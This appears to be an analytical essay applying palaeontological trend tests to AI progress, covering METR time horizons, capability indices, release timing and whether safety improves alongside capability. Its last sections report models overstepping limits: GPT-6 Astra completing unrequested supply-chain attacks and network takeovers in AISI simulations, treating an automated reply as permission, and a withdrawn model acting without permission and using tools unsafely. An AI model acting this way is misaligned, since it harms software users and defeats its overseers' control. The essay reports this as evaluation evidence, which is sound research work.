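Hunt's *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* reports that, among 251 sequences from 53 lineages, directional change was the best model for 5%, a random walk for 49% and stasis for 46%. Later surveys found directional change in 9% of 709 sequences and 12% of 450. These figures may be too high. *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences*, a similar survey that found direction in under 10% of cases, calls its figure "almost certainly an overestimate" because of bias in what investigators study.

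People can easily see a direction in data that other models fit better, as in one of Hunt's cases. A biologist had cited a sequence of trilobites, extinct relatives of crabs and insects, as an example of gradual change in the number of body rings. The directional model received only 12% of the statistical support, compared with 38% for a random walk and 50% for a single sudden jump between two stable periods.

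The method can also miss a real cause. Many tests found no direction in a very detailed record of fossil stickleback fish that were losing their armour. Hunt and his colleagues then fitted a model in which selection pulls a trait quickly towards an optimum and holds it there, and found much stronger support for it than for a random walk. If AI systems mastered a benchmark within a year and then stayed near the top, their scores would follow the same pattern, so a test for constant direction could miss the rapid improvement.

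### Records without improvement

Biologists' tests assume that new lineages descend from old ones, but a rising frontier could have an even simpler explanation that doesn't involve descent. If each new AI system's ability were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the highest ability so far would still tend to rise as more systems were built, even if developers learned nothing from one system to the next.

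| Systems so far | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected number of records so far | Chance that the next system sets a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,001 |

The best system so far can keep improving even if the average never moves, so a rising frontier isn't enough to show that AI systems in general are getting better. Without a trend, though, new records become rarer, because the newest of *n* systems has only a one in *n* chance of being the best. This is true for any shape of distribution and any scale, because it depends only on how the systems rank.

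Records have come too often for this explanation. METR had measured 33 models by January 2026. If their abilities came from an unchanging distribution, testing twelve more should produce about 0.3 new records on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview set two between February and May. METR's tendency to test models it expects to be strong doesn't account for the extra records. If METR tests the best models available, a record on its chart is also a record among the models it left out, and records are even rarer in a larger pool.

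More attempts can exaggerate a trend. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (2022) reports that directional changes among mammals accumulated almost exponentially, but the number of lineages grew just as fast, so the rate per lineage stayed nearly constant at 0.125. Similarly, the number of impressive AI releases per year could rise because more companies entered the market, even if each company produced them at the same rate.

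### Successors and predecessors

McShea designed his tests for species, so applying them to AI is an analogy. In some ways AI is easier to study. Palaeontologists can rarely identify an ancestor and its descendant, whereas AI developers usually announce which model replaces which, and anyone with access to both can run them on the same test.

Comparing a model with its successor is most informative when both score in the middle of a benchmark's range. GPT-2 scores close to zero on most current benchmarks, so its successors had little room to do worse. Improvement is similarly hard to detect once a test is saturated.

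| Earlier model | Later model | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | ECI | 125.8 | 121.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5 | ECI | 125.8 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ECI | 149.6 | 155.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |

METR's horizons give the same result for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Lewis points out that the horizon had also more than doubled from Opus 4.1 to 4.5. That makes four improvements in five pairs, counting each pair once. The count alone is weak evidence, since five coin tosses give at least four heads 19% of the time, and nobody chose these pairs at random. The sizes of the gains are stronger evidence, especially from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whose uncertainty intervals are far apart. But several releases came between those two, so the comparison supports net progress in Ayala's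 sense but not uniform progress.

Fitting Hunt's models to a single developer's releases would rarely distinguish directional change from a random walk. Suppose six successive releases changed a score by +6, +8, −3, +5, +9 and +5 points. With the small-sample correction, directional change gets 61% of the support and a random walk gets 39%. If the next six releases repeated these changes, directional change would get 99%.

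Comparing models that are further apart can reveal a direction that is hard to see between neighbouring releases. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), on human evolution, explains that a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. Suppose each release improves a score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A model beats its immediate predecessor only 60% of the time, but it beats the model 16 releases earlier 84% of the time and the model 64 releases earlier 98% of the time. A single disappointing release is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped.

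Measurement error makes the average step harder to estimate. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that Hunt's method does not reliably separate real volatility from measurement error, so it can overstate or understate the direction. Benchmark scores published without error estimates would cause the same problem.

### Smaller, cheaper and open models

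The leading companies are the worst ones to test for drift, because if scores drifted at random, the leaders would be the companies that happened to drift upwards. If ten developers started level and released ten models each, with every release equally likely to be 4 ECI points better or worse than the last, the luckiest would end up about 19 points above its starting point on average, and the second luckiest about 13. OpenAI gained 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Anthropic gained nearly 26 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. Those gains are larger, but not by enough to rule out drift of this size.

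The other developers' results would distinguish the two explanations. Under drift, about as many of those developers should have got worse as got better, and if one developer had moved ahead by chance, there would be no reason to expect the rest to catch up.

Other developers do catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download and run, reached the frontier's ECI level about three months later on average. Imitation explains some of this, since developers can copy published methods or train a model on a rival model's answers. But imitation also pushes most developers in the same direction, which makes the trend driven.

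Small models have improved too. Stanford University's AI Index reported that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion had passed the same mark. Chance variation among the top-scoring models would not explain why a model 142 times smaller could match an earlier leader. Falling prices for a fixed score are also evidence of improvement.

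These figures share a weakness, since each describes the best model in its class. More attempts at small models would produce better records among them, and developers may have trained them on tasks like those in MMLU. A stricter test would check whether the median rose from year to year across every model that a fixed list of developers released.

McShea's test of the minimum needs a similar adjustment. The worst AI system has not improved, because it is still easy to train a useless one. A more sensible minimum is the weakest model that a leading company sells for a given purpose, though the company decides which model that is.

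The test of skewed subgroups is even harder to transfer, because its result depends on the scale. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours have a long upper tail when measured in hours but are evenly spaced when measured in doublings, so the trend looks driven only on the first scale. Checking the minimum and comparing successors with predecessors avoid this problem because they only require ranking the values.

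### When a new version gets worse

A trend can be upward overall even when performance on particular tasks falls. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

All 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version reliably worked out whether a number was prime. On a list with no primes, the same change would have looked like a large improvement.

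The June version also has a lower ECI than the March one, so it may have been slightly weaker overall, but the prime-number result adds little support for that. A fall or sudden rise on one task is good evidence of a change in ability only if the test can distinguish it from a change of habit.

### What developers choose to release

Failed species sometimes leave fossils, but AI developers can discard a failed model without telling anyone. They also design each model deliberately, combine ideas from several earlier ones, and decide when to release and withdraw it.

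Discarding failures can produce real improvement. If a company trains ten models of differing ability and keeps the best, its customers get a better model. But if the ten models are equally able and their test scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will, on average, score about 3 points above its true level through luck alone.

If the company repeats this with ten candidates every year, each year's score is inflated by the same 3 points, so this creates no trend. If it moves from ten candidates to a hundred, the inflation grows to 5 points, so scores rise by 2 points even though the models haven't improved.

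If a company releases a model only when it outscores the previous release, every release will look like an improvement, however many failed candidates came between. This biases comparisons of successive releases. The remedy is to compare them on a test that the company didn't use to choose between candidates.

Withdrawing AI models can also create a trend. Pigot, Owens and Orme (2012), in *Speciation and Extinction Drive the Appearance of Directional Range Size Evolution*, showed that the areas species occupy can seem to change in a consistent direction under random models of evolution with no built-in direction. Similarly, if a company sells three models that score 40, 60 and 80 and withdraws the weakest, its average rises from 60 to 70 even though no model has changed.

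### Release dates and training dates

Even when each new model is better than the last, how often companies release models affects how fast progress seems to be. Lewis shows this with an index that only ranks models. Suppose Anthropic has a far better model than anyone else, and every other company gives up. If Anthropic releases the model after six months, the top rank rises by one and progress seems to have slowed. If it also releases 100 small upgrades along the way, the top rank rises much more, although the final model and its release date are the same.

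Counting records has this weakness too, since each of the 100 upgrades would be a record. Lewis finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, but the ECI is less affected, because adding the 100 upgrades should leave the gap between the first and last models nearly unchanged.

A chart by release date shows when people could use a model, which can be many months after its developers finished training it. Charting by training date shows more closely when developers had learned how to build the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after testing and adjusting it. By release date, the ECI rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Moving GPT-4 back about 200 days, but not GPT-5, lowers the rate to about 8 points a year. The true effect depends on how long OpenAI held GPT-5 before releasing it.

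If companies held every model for the same time before release, the line would shift sideways but keep its slope. The slope changes only if the delay changes. Suppose a company finishes training two models 24 months apart, then holds the first for seven months and the second for one. The releases are 18 months apart, so progress looks a third faster by release date than by training date. If the company grew more cautious and held the second model longer than the first, progress would look slower by release date.

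## Inferring the speed and shape of the trend

Anyone who fits a line to frontier scores is claiming more than that later systems do better, whichever dates go on the horizontal axis. The slope gives a rate of progress, and the line's shape (straight, bending upwards or levelling off) shows whether that rate is changing. Extending the line beyond the newest system gives a forecast.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon:

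log₂(horizon) = *a* + *b* × release date.

If *b* is 2 per year, the horizon doubles every six months. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon, measured in minutes, grows exponentially.

### The choice of starting date

The doubling time depends heavily on which systems are included in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for three starting dates. The last column below projects Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon two years forward at each of the current suite's rates.

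| Systems released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year, current suite | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

The three forecasts are for tasks of less than two, about six and about 40 working weeks of 40 hours each, and the arithmetic is correct in all three. A trend line fitted to data from 2019 onward averages slow years with fast ones, so it will predict next year poorly if the pace has changed. A line fitted from 2024 onward leaves out the slow years but relies on few systems, and METR had measured only 11 frontier systems on the current suite.

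A short series is also more sensitive to error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that the tasks with the longest recorded times probably take less time than recorded, since some rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. One rough correction lowers the best systems' horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon alone by 30% raises the doubling time since GPT-5 from 104 days to 148, but raises the doubling time since GPT-4 only from 138 days to 148.

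*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, have overlapping error ranges. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the best systems had time horizons between one and four hours in 2025, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. A few lucky passes could therefore have changed the rate measured for that year.

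The estimated doubling time still depends on the starting date after METR's March correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158, while a chart by Dror Poleg gives about 188 days for the whole series.

Choosing between the rates requires some idea of why the pace changed. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a large share of computing spending and companies can no longer expand it as quickly.

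### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the old-suite horizons of 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted

horizon = ceiling × σ(*δ*₁ × release date + *δ*₂),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. The curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. METR's original paper had put that turning point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025.

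They also propose a model with two components:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

The *base* component is what a model can do without working through a problem at length. The *reasoning* component is how much that extra work helps, and it is zero for models that don't do it. If each component follows its own S-curve, the turning point is 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning models arrived just as gains from older methods were slowing, and horizons will level off unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

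The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both splines | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

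This comparison is weaker evidence against METR's exponential than it appears, because squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest systems. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts about 1,000 times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. The single S-curve was also fitted to minimise these errors, whereas METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the minutes, and the two-component models to maximise the probability of the observed passes and failures.

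The last row shows how much this matters. The two-component exponential's error is more than eight times METR's. It could have matched METR's error if it had been fitted to minutes, because it becomes METR's exponential when *γ*₂ is close to zero.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also warn that they measured every error on the data used for fitting and that their two-component models have more parameters than METR's line. They say they want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

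Later systems allow a better test of the S-curve, which should be at half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. On the old suite, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) one of 109, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 systems, reached 289 minutes on that suite, although the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes.

Opus 4.6 then reached a horizon of 719 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview at least 960, both on the current suite. The change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the fitted ceiling by 55% gives about 310 minutes, which is still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon and slightly below the bottom of its 95% interval, so the fitted ceiling was almost certainly too low.

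The slow exponential also predicted poorly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have given only about 228 minutes by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

METR's general reason for not fitting S-curves is that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This explains how the fitted ceiling could be so far off, but it also means METR's data can't rule out a slowdown that hasn't started yet.

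Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion by fitting four shapes of growth in ability: a straight line, two curves that speed up and one that levels off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067. A commenter from METR suggested that results going back to GPT-2 would count against some of the shapes, but when Moss added the older systems, the four still fitted almost equally well. Their forecasts differ, since the curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that take a person a month, while the other three eventually do.

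Some evidence suggests that base ability has not plateaued. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the time horizon of models when they don't write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon is only about three minutes, but the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Training in reasoning may also improve a model's immediate answers, so the result doesn't completely isolate base ability.

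### Searching for a speed-up

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in the capability scores that later became the ECI. Their method fits two straight lines that meet at a break, estimates the date of the break, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. It put the break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold.

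In tests on simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, the method usually detected a real doubling of pace within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. These false positives arise because the method can place the change at any date, so it tends to land on the one where chance has bent the line most.

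If we initially think a speed-up is as likely as not, and the method catches 90% of real ones, a positive result raises the probability of a speed-up to about 70%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further study.

METR's data offer some support. The original paper noted that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 1.75-fold speed-up, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. Agreement between the two series is good evidence as long as they don't share a fault.

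### A possible shared cause

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that they might. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models.

A change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose models gain 1 unit of general knowledge and 2 units of reasoning every year. An index that is three quarters knowledge and one quarter reasoning rises by 1.25 units a year. If new benchmarks make it three quarters reasoning, it rises by 1.75 units a year, or 40% faster, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

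METR's suite similarly moves from single-step tasks, which make up roughly the easiest quarter, to longer ones. If a task has 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97.5% raises the chance of finishing the task from 36% to 60%. Steady improvement therefore produces faster gains once the longer tasks start to affect the total score. Lewis finds that systems' total scores begin to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the single-step tasks end.

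He also finds that, in the ECI's model, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration in 2024.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The ECI's model estimates and adjusts for each benchmark's slope, so steeper slopes alone cause no distortion if every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Lewis acknowledges that his findings would look the same if progress had really sped up and the tests had also become more discriminating. The re-analysis by Nguyen and Fithian does not settle the question either. Their estimates of ability closely match METR's published horizons, but they assume that single-step and longer tasks have the same slope, which Lewis doubts.

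One way to tell the explanations apart is to calculate one version of the index from benchmarks released before 2024 and another from those released after. If progress sped up, both versions should bend in 2024. If the tests caused the bend, each version should be fairly straight, with the newer one steeper throughout. Lewis didn't try this because the data are already sparse, and splitting them could hide a real bend. Testing more 2023 models on the newer benchmarks would help.

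Smaller models could provide another check, because they reach each level later than the frontier does. If the bend comes from a join between parts of the test, small models should start improving faster when they reach that join, perhaps in 2025. If the bend comes from better methods that every developer adopted, small models should start improving faster at about the same time as the frontier.

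### Claims that survive a change of scale

Whether growth is linear, exponential or S-shaped, and whether it has a turning point, depends on the units. Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a turning point in June 2025 when plotted in minutes, but the same curve plotted in doublings has none, because its growth slows from the start.

A sudden break is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose a score of 10 is rising by 1 point a year and abruptly starts rising by 2. If we square the scores, the rate at that moment jumps from 20 to 40, so it still doubles. Any smooth change of scale preserves this ratio, because the system is at almost the same level just before and just after the break. However, frontier data are too sparse to distinguish a sudden break from a gradual bend, and a scale that changes abruptly at one level can create or remove a break. Lewis argues that the tests may have done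 this.

Changing the scale in a way that preserves order, whether smoothly or not, doesn't affect claims about order and dates, or a claim that systems will never pass a certain level. The fitted ceiling of about 200 minutes was therefore a riskier prediction than the turning point, because one system above the ceiling on the same test is enough to refute it in any units.

### Forecasts made in advance

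Someone fitting a curve to past results can try several shapes and starting dates and keep the most convincing combination. A forecast published in advance is a harder test, because nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome.

Cotra published forecasts for software engineering in early 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record with a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after publishing her forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", close to what the old trend had predicted for December.

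METR's January doubling times allow a similar check, since METR published them before Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview appeared on its chart. Extrapolating them from Opus 4.5 to April 2026, when Mythos Preview was released, gives horizons of about 9 hours for the trend starting in 2019, 11 hours for the one starting in 2023 and 15 hours for the one starting in 2024. The 2024 trend, which is the fastest, came closest to Mythos Preview's measured horizon. But this is a single result near the limit of what the suite can measure, so it is better evidence against the slowest rate than for the fastest.

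Forecasts usually fail when something changes that the earlier data could not show. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models came out. Because they made this forecast afterwards, it tests the method less strictly than one published in advance would.

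A forecast also has to specify how it will be scored. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is well below 20 hours or far above it, depending on how METR scores cheating, so the scoring rule could determine whether a prediction of "20 hours by the end of 2026" is correct. The forecast should also name the task suite, since changing suites moved GPT-5's horizon by more than half a doubling.

Some published predictions have not yet been tested. On Ho and colleagues' straight line, the frontier reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, which is above GPT-5 by about 1.7 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues' two-component model stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so only systems released after that date can show which of the two fits better.

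## Whether safety shows a trend of its own

The trends discussed so far concern capability. People also claim that AI systems are getting safer or more dangerous, and they may mean any of four things.

- *Dangerous capability* is how much harm a system could do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network.
- *Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it stays within the limits of its task.
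- *Safeguard strength* is how well the developer's protections hold, for example against users who want forbidden help.
- *Harm in use* is the damage that follows once people put the system to work.

Capability and propensity can change separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate rises from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. But AISI had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously, so propensity did not visibly change.

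They can also move in opposite directions, as they did between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs in which the model took control of a hardened simulated network | none | all | Sol |
| Simulated security tests in which it completed an attack that nobody had asked for | 6.3% | 29.2% | Sol |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour on internal coding tasks | – | about half as many as Sol | Astra |
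| Resistance to users seeking forbidden help | lower | higher | Astra |

AISI produced the two results that favour Sol, and Help Net Security reported them in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two that favour Astra come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The hardened network was easier to attack than a real company's would be. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These weaknesses don't explain why Sol always failed while Astra never did. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so this capability was still growing after the success rate reached its maximum.

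### Falling rates and rising totals

Harm in use depends on the other three properties and on how much people use the system:

harm = actions × misbehaviour rate × share that safeguards miss × average damage.

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a year and misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000, causing 1,000 incidents. Its successor misbehaves in only 1 of every 10,000 actions, but people use it for a hundred times as many actions. The successor causes 10,000 incidents a year, ten times as many as before, even though its rate of misbehavior is a tenth of the earlier system's.

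The rate has improved, which matters to someone deciding whether to give the system one task, but the total has got worse, which matters to someone who runs a website that any of these systems might attack. The total falls only if the rate falls faster than use grows. If the number of actions doubles every year, the rate has to halve every year to keep the total level.

The other two terms can reverse the answer again. If safeguards used to miss half of all incidents and now miss 1 in 50, harmful incidents fall from 500 to 200. But if a more capable system does three times as much damage per incident, total damage rises by 20%.

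### Safety scores that follow capability

A score on a safety benchmark can rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

The analysis used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, with each benchmark rescaled to the same average and spread. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores.

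Next they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing the scores on benchmarks where a lower number was safer. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to get less safe scores.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
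| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refuses harmful requests despite attempts to get round its training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
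| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the top four safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. That is a sensible threshold for 26 models, since two unrelated measures would correlate beyond 0.4 in either direction only about 4% of the time. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability.

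ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. A model can classify flattery as dishonest and still flatter people. Ren and colleagues suggest this difference as an explanation but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments had often led to the wrong conclusion.

Whether a safety score follows capability can also depend on its formula. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always states 99% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is slightly overconfident. But the Brier score, which measures average squared error, is 0.24 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Lower is better, so the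 second model scores better because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

Ren and colleagues propose that designers of safety benchmarks report these correlations and look for properties that don't improve with capability alone. They also propose that developers claim progress on safety only when it is *differential*, meaning that safety has improved relative to capability. A milder rule would be to compare safety methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues think people would ignore it, as they have ignored similar rules.

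This standard suits deciding which research deserves credit for safety, but it is too strict for judging whether systems are safer. If a chatbot stops recommending a dangerous combination of drugs, its users are safer whether the cause was safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues themselves accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but add that these systems can do more harm when misused, as the WMDP result suggests. A safety measure that includes the accidents capability prevents should therefore also include the misuse it makes possible.

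A negative correlation also ties a safety score to capability. WMDP, at −0.88, is about as strongly correlated with capability as QuALITY, at 0.89, but in the opposite direction. A company can't improve its WMDP score by making its model more capable, which is why Ren and colleagues don't regard that benchmark as open to abuse. But without countermeasures, the trend in the score would mostly be the capability trend in reverse.

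Evidence from later models covers jailbreak resistance but not truthfulness, ethics or bias, where the study's 2024 correlations may no longer hold. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which agrees with the low correlations Ren and colleagues found for jailbreaks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. According to the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in late 2026 that jailbreak resistance had fallen in GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two most capable models it had released for cybersecurity.

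### Tendencies with a best amount

Capability scales assume that more ability never makes success less likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for propensities, where too much can be as bad as too little. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so only a moderately cautious system makes the best choice.

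Their model gives each task an "ideal band":

chance of success = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)).

- *θ* is the strength of the system's propensity.
- *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band.
- *a* controls how sharply success falls off outside the band, and is larger for narrow bands.
- *A* rescales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band.
- σ is the S-shaped curve used in the ECI.

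Suppose the band runs from −2 to 2 and the slope before adjustment is 1. A system with a propensity of 0 always succeeds, one at 2 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 or −3 succeeds about 17% of the time. If three successive models had propensities of −3, 0 and 3, they would score about 17%, 100% and 17%. A capability scale would rate the oldest and newest models equally, although they fail for opposite reasons and would need correcting in opposite directions.

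If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve. Some safety properties fit this case, since it is hard to see how a system could be too reluctant to attack strangers' computers. Persistence does not, because a model can have too much of it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but more likely to carry on without permission and use outside tools when that could be unsafe. A simple score for persistence would count both changes as progress.

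Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in 12 models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They told each model to show each propensity at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, and the measured values usually correlated with the instructed ones at 0.9 or more. The measure therefore detects changes in behaviour. But because a sentence of instructions can change a model's propensities, a trend across models means little unless they all received the same instructions.

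Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that knowing models' propensities only slightly improved predictions of which questions the models would answer correctly. They tested this on six benchmarks not designed to test propensities. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Adding propensities raised this figure by an average of 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks left out of the fit. On new questions from benchmarks included in the fit, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. They expect propensities to matter more when systems carry out long tasks, but have not yet tested this.

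For some tendencies, testers can avoid the problem by counting both kinds of mistake. A model that refused every request would never give harmful help, but it would be useless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra gave fewer unsafe answers than earlier models and refused fewer harmless requests. Because Astra did better on both measures, it dominates the earlier models, and nobody has to decide how many needless refusals are worth one unsafe answer.

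### The same two models in different tests

OpenAI audited behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI described it as "better aligned". Later the same month, AISI reported that Astra completed unrequested *supply-chain attacks* in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These attacks put malicious code into software that other people use.

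AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures describe the models without one of their main safeguards. Nothing in the simulation could reach a real computer. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no attacks, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that GPT-5.5 took fewer tests. A trend across all three models is therefore less reliable than the comparison between Sol and Astra.

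When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of bounds, Astra attacked much less often, though it still completed some attacks. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

AISI's and OpenAI's results can both be right because they cover different situations. Suppose that Sol misbehaves in 2 of every 10,000 ordinary tasks and Astra in 1 (these rates are invented), and that both behave as AISI found in situations like its simulations. If all misbehaviour counts equally, Astra is worse overall when more than about one task in 2,300 resembles AISI's simulations, and better when fewer do. Which model is better overall therefore depends on the mix of tasks, just as the ranking of a programming system and a translation system depends on the weights given to programming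 and translation.

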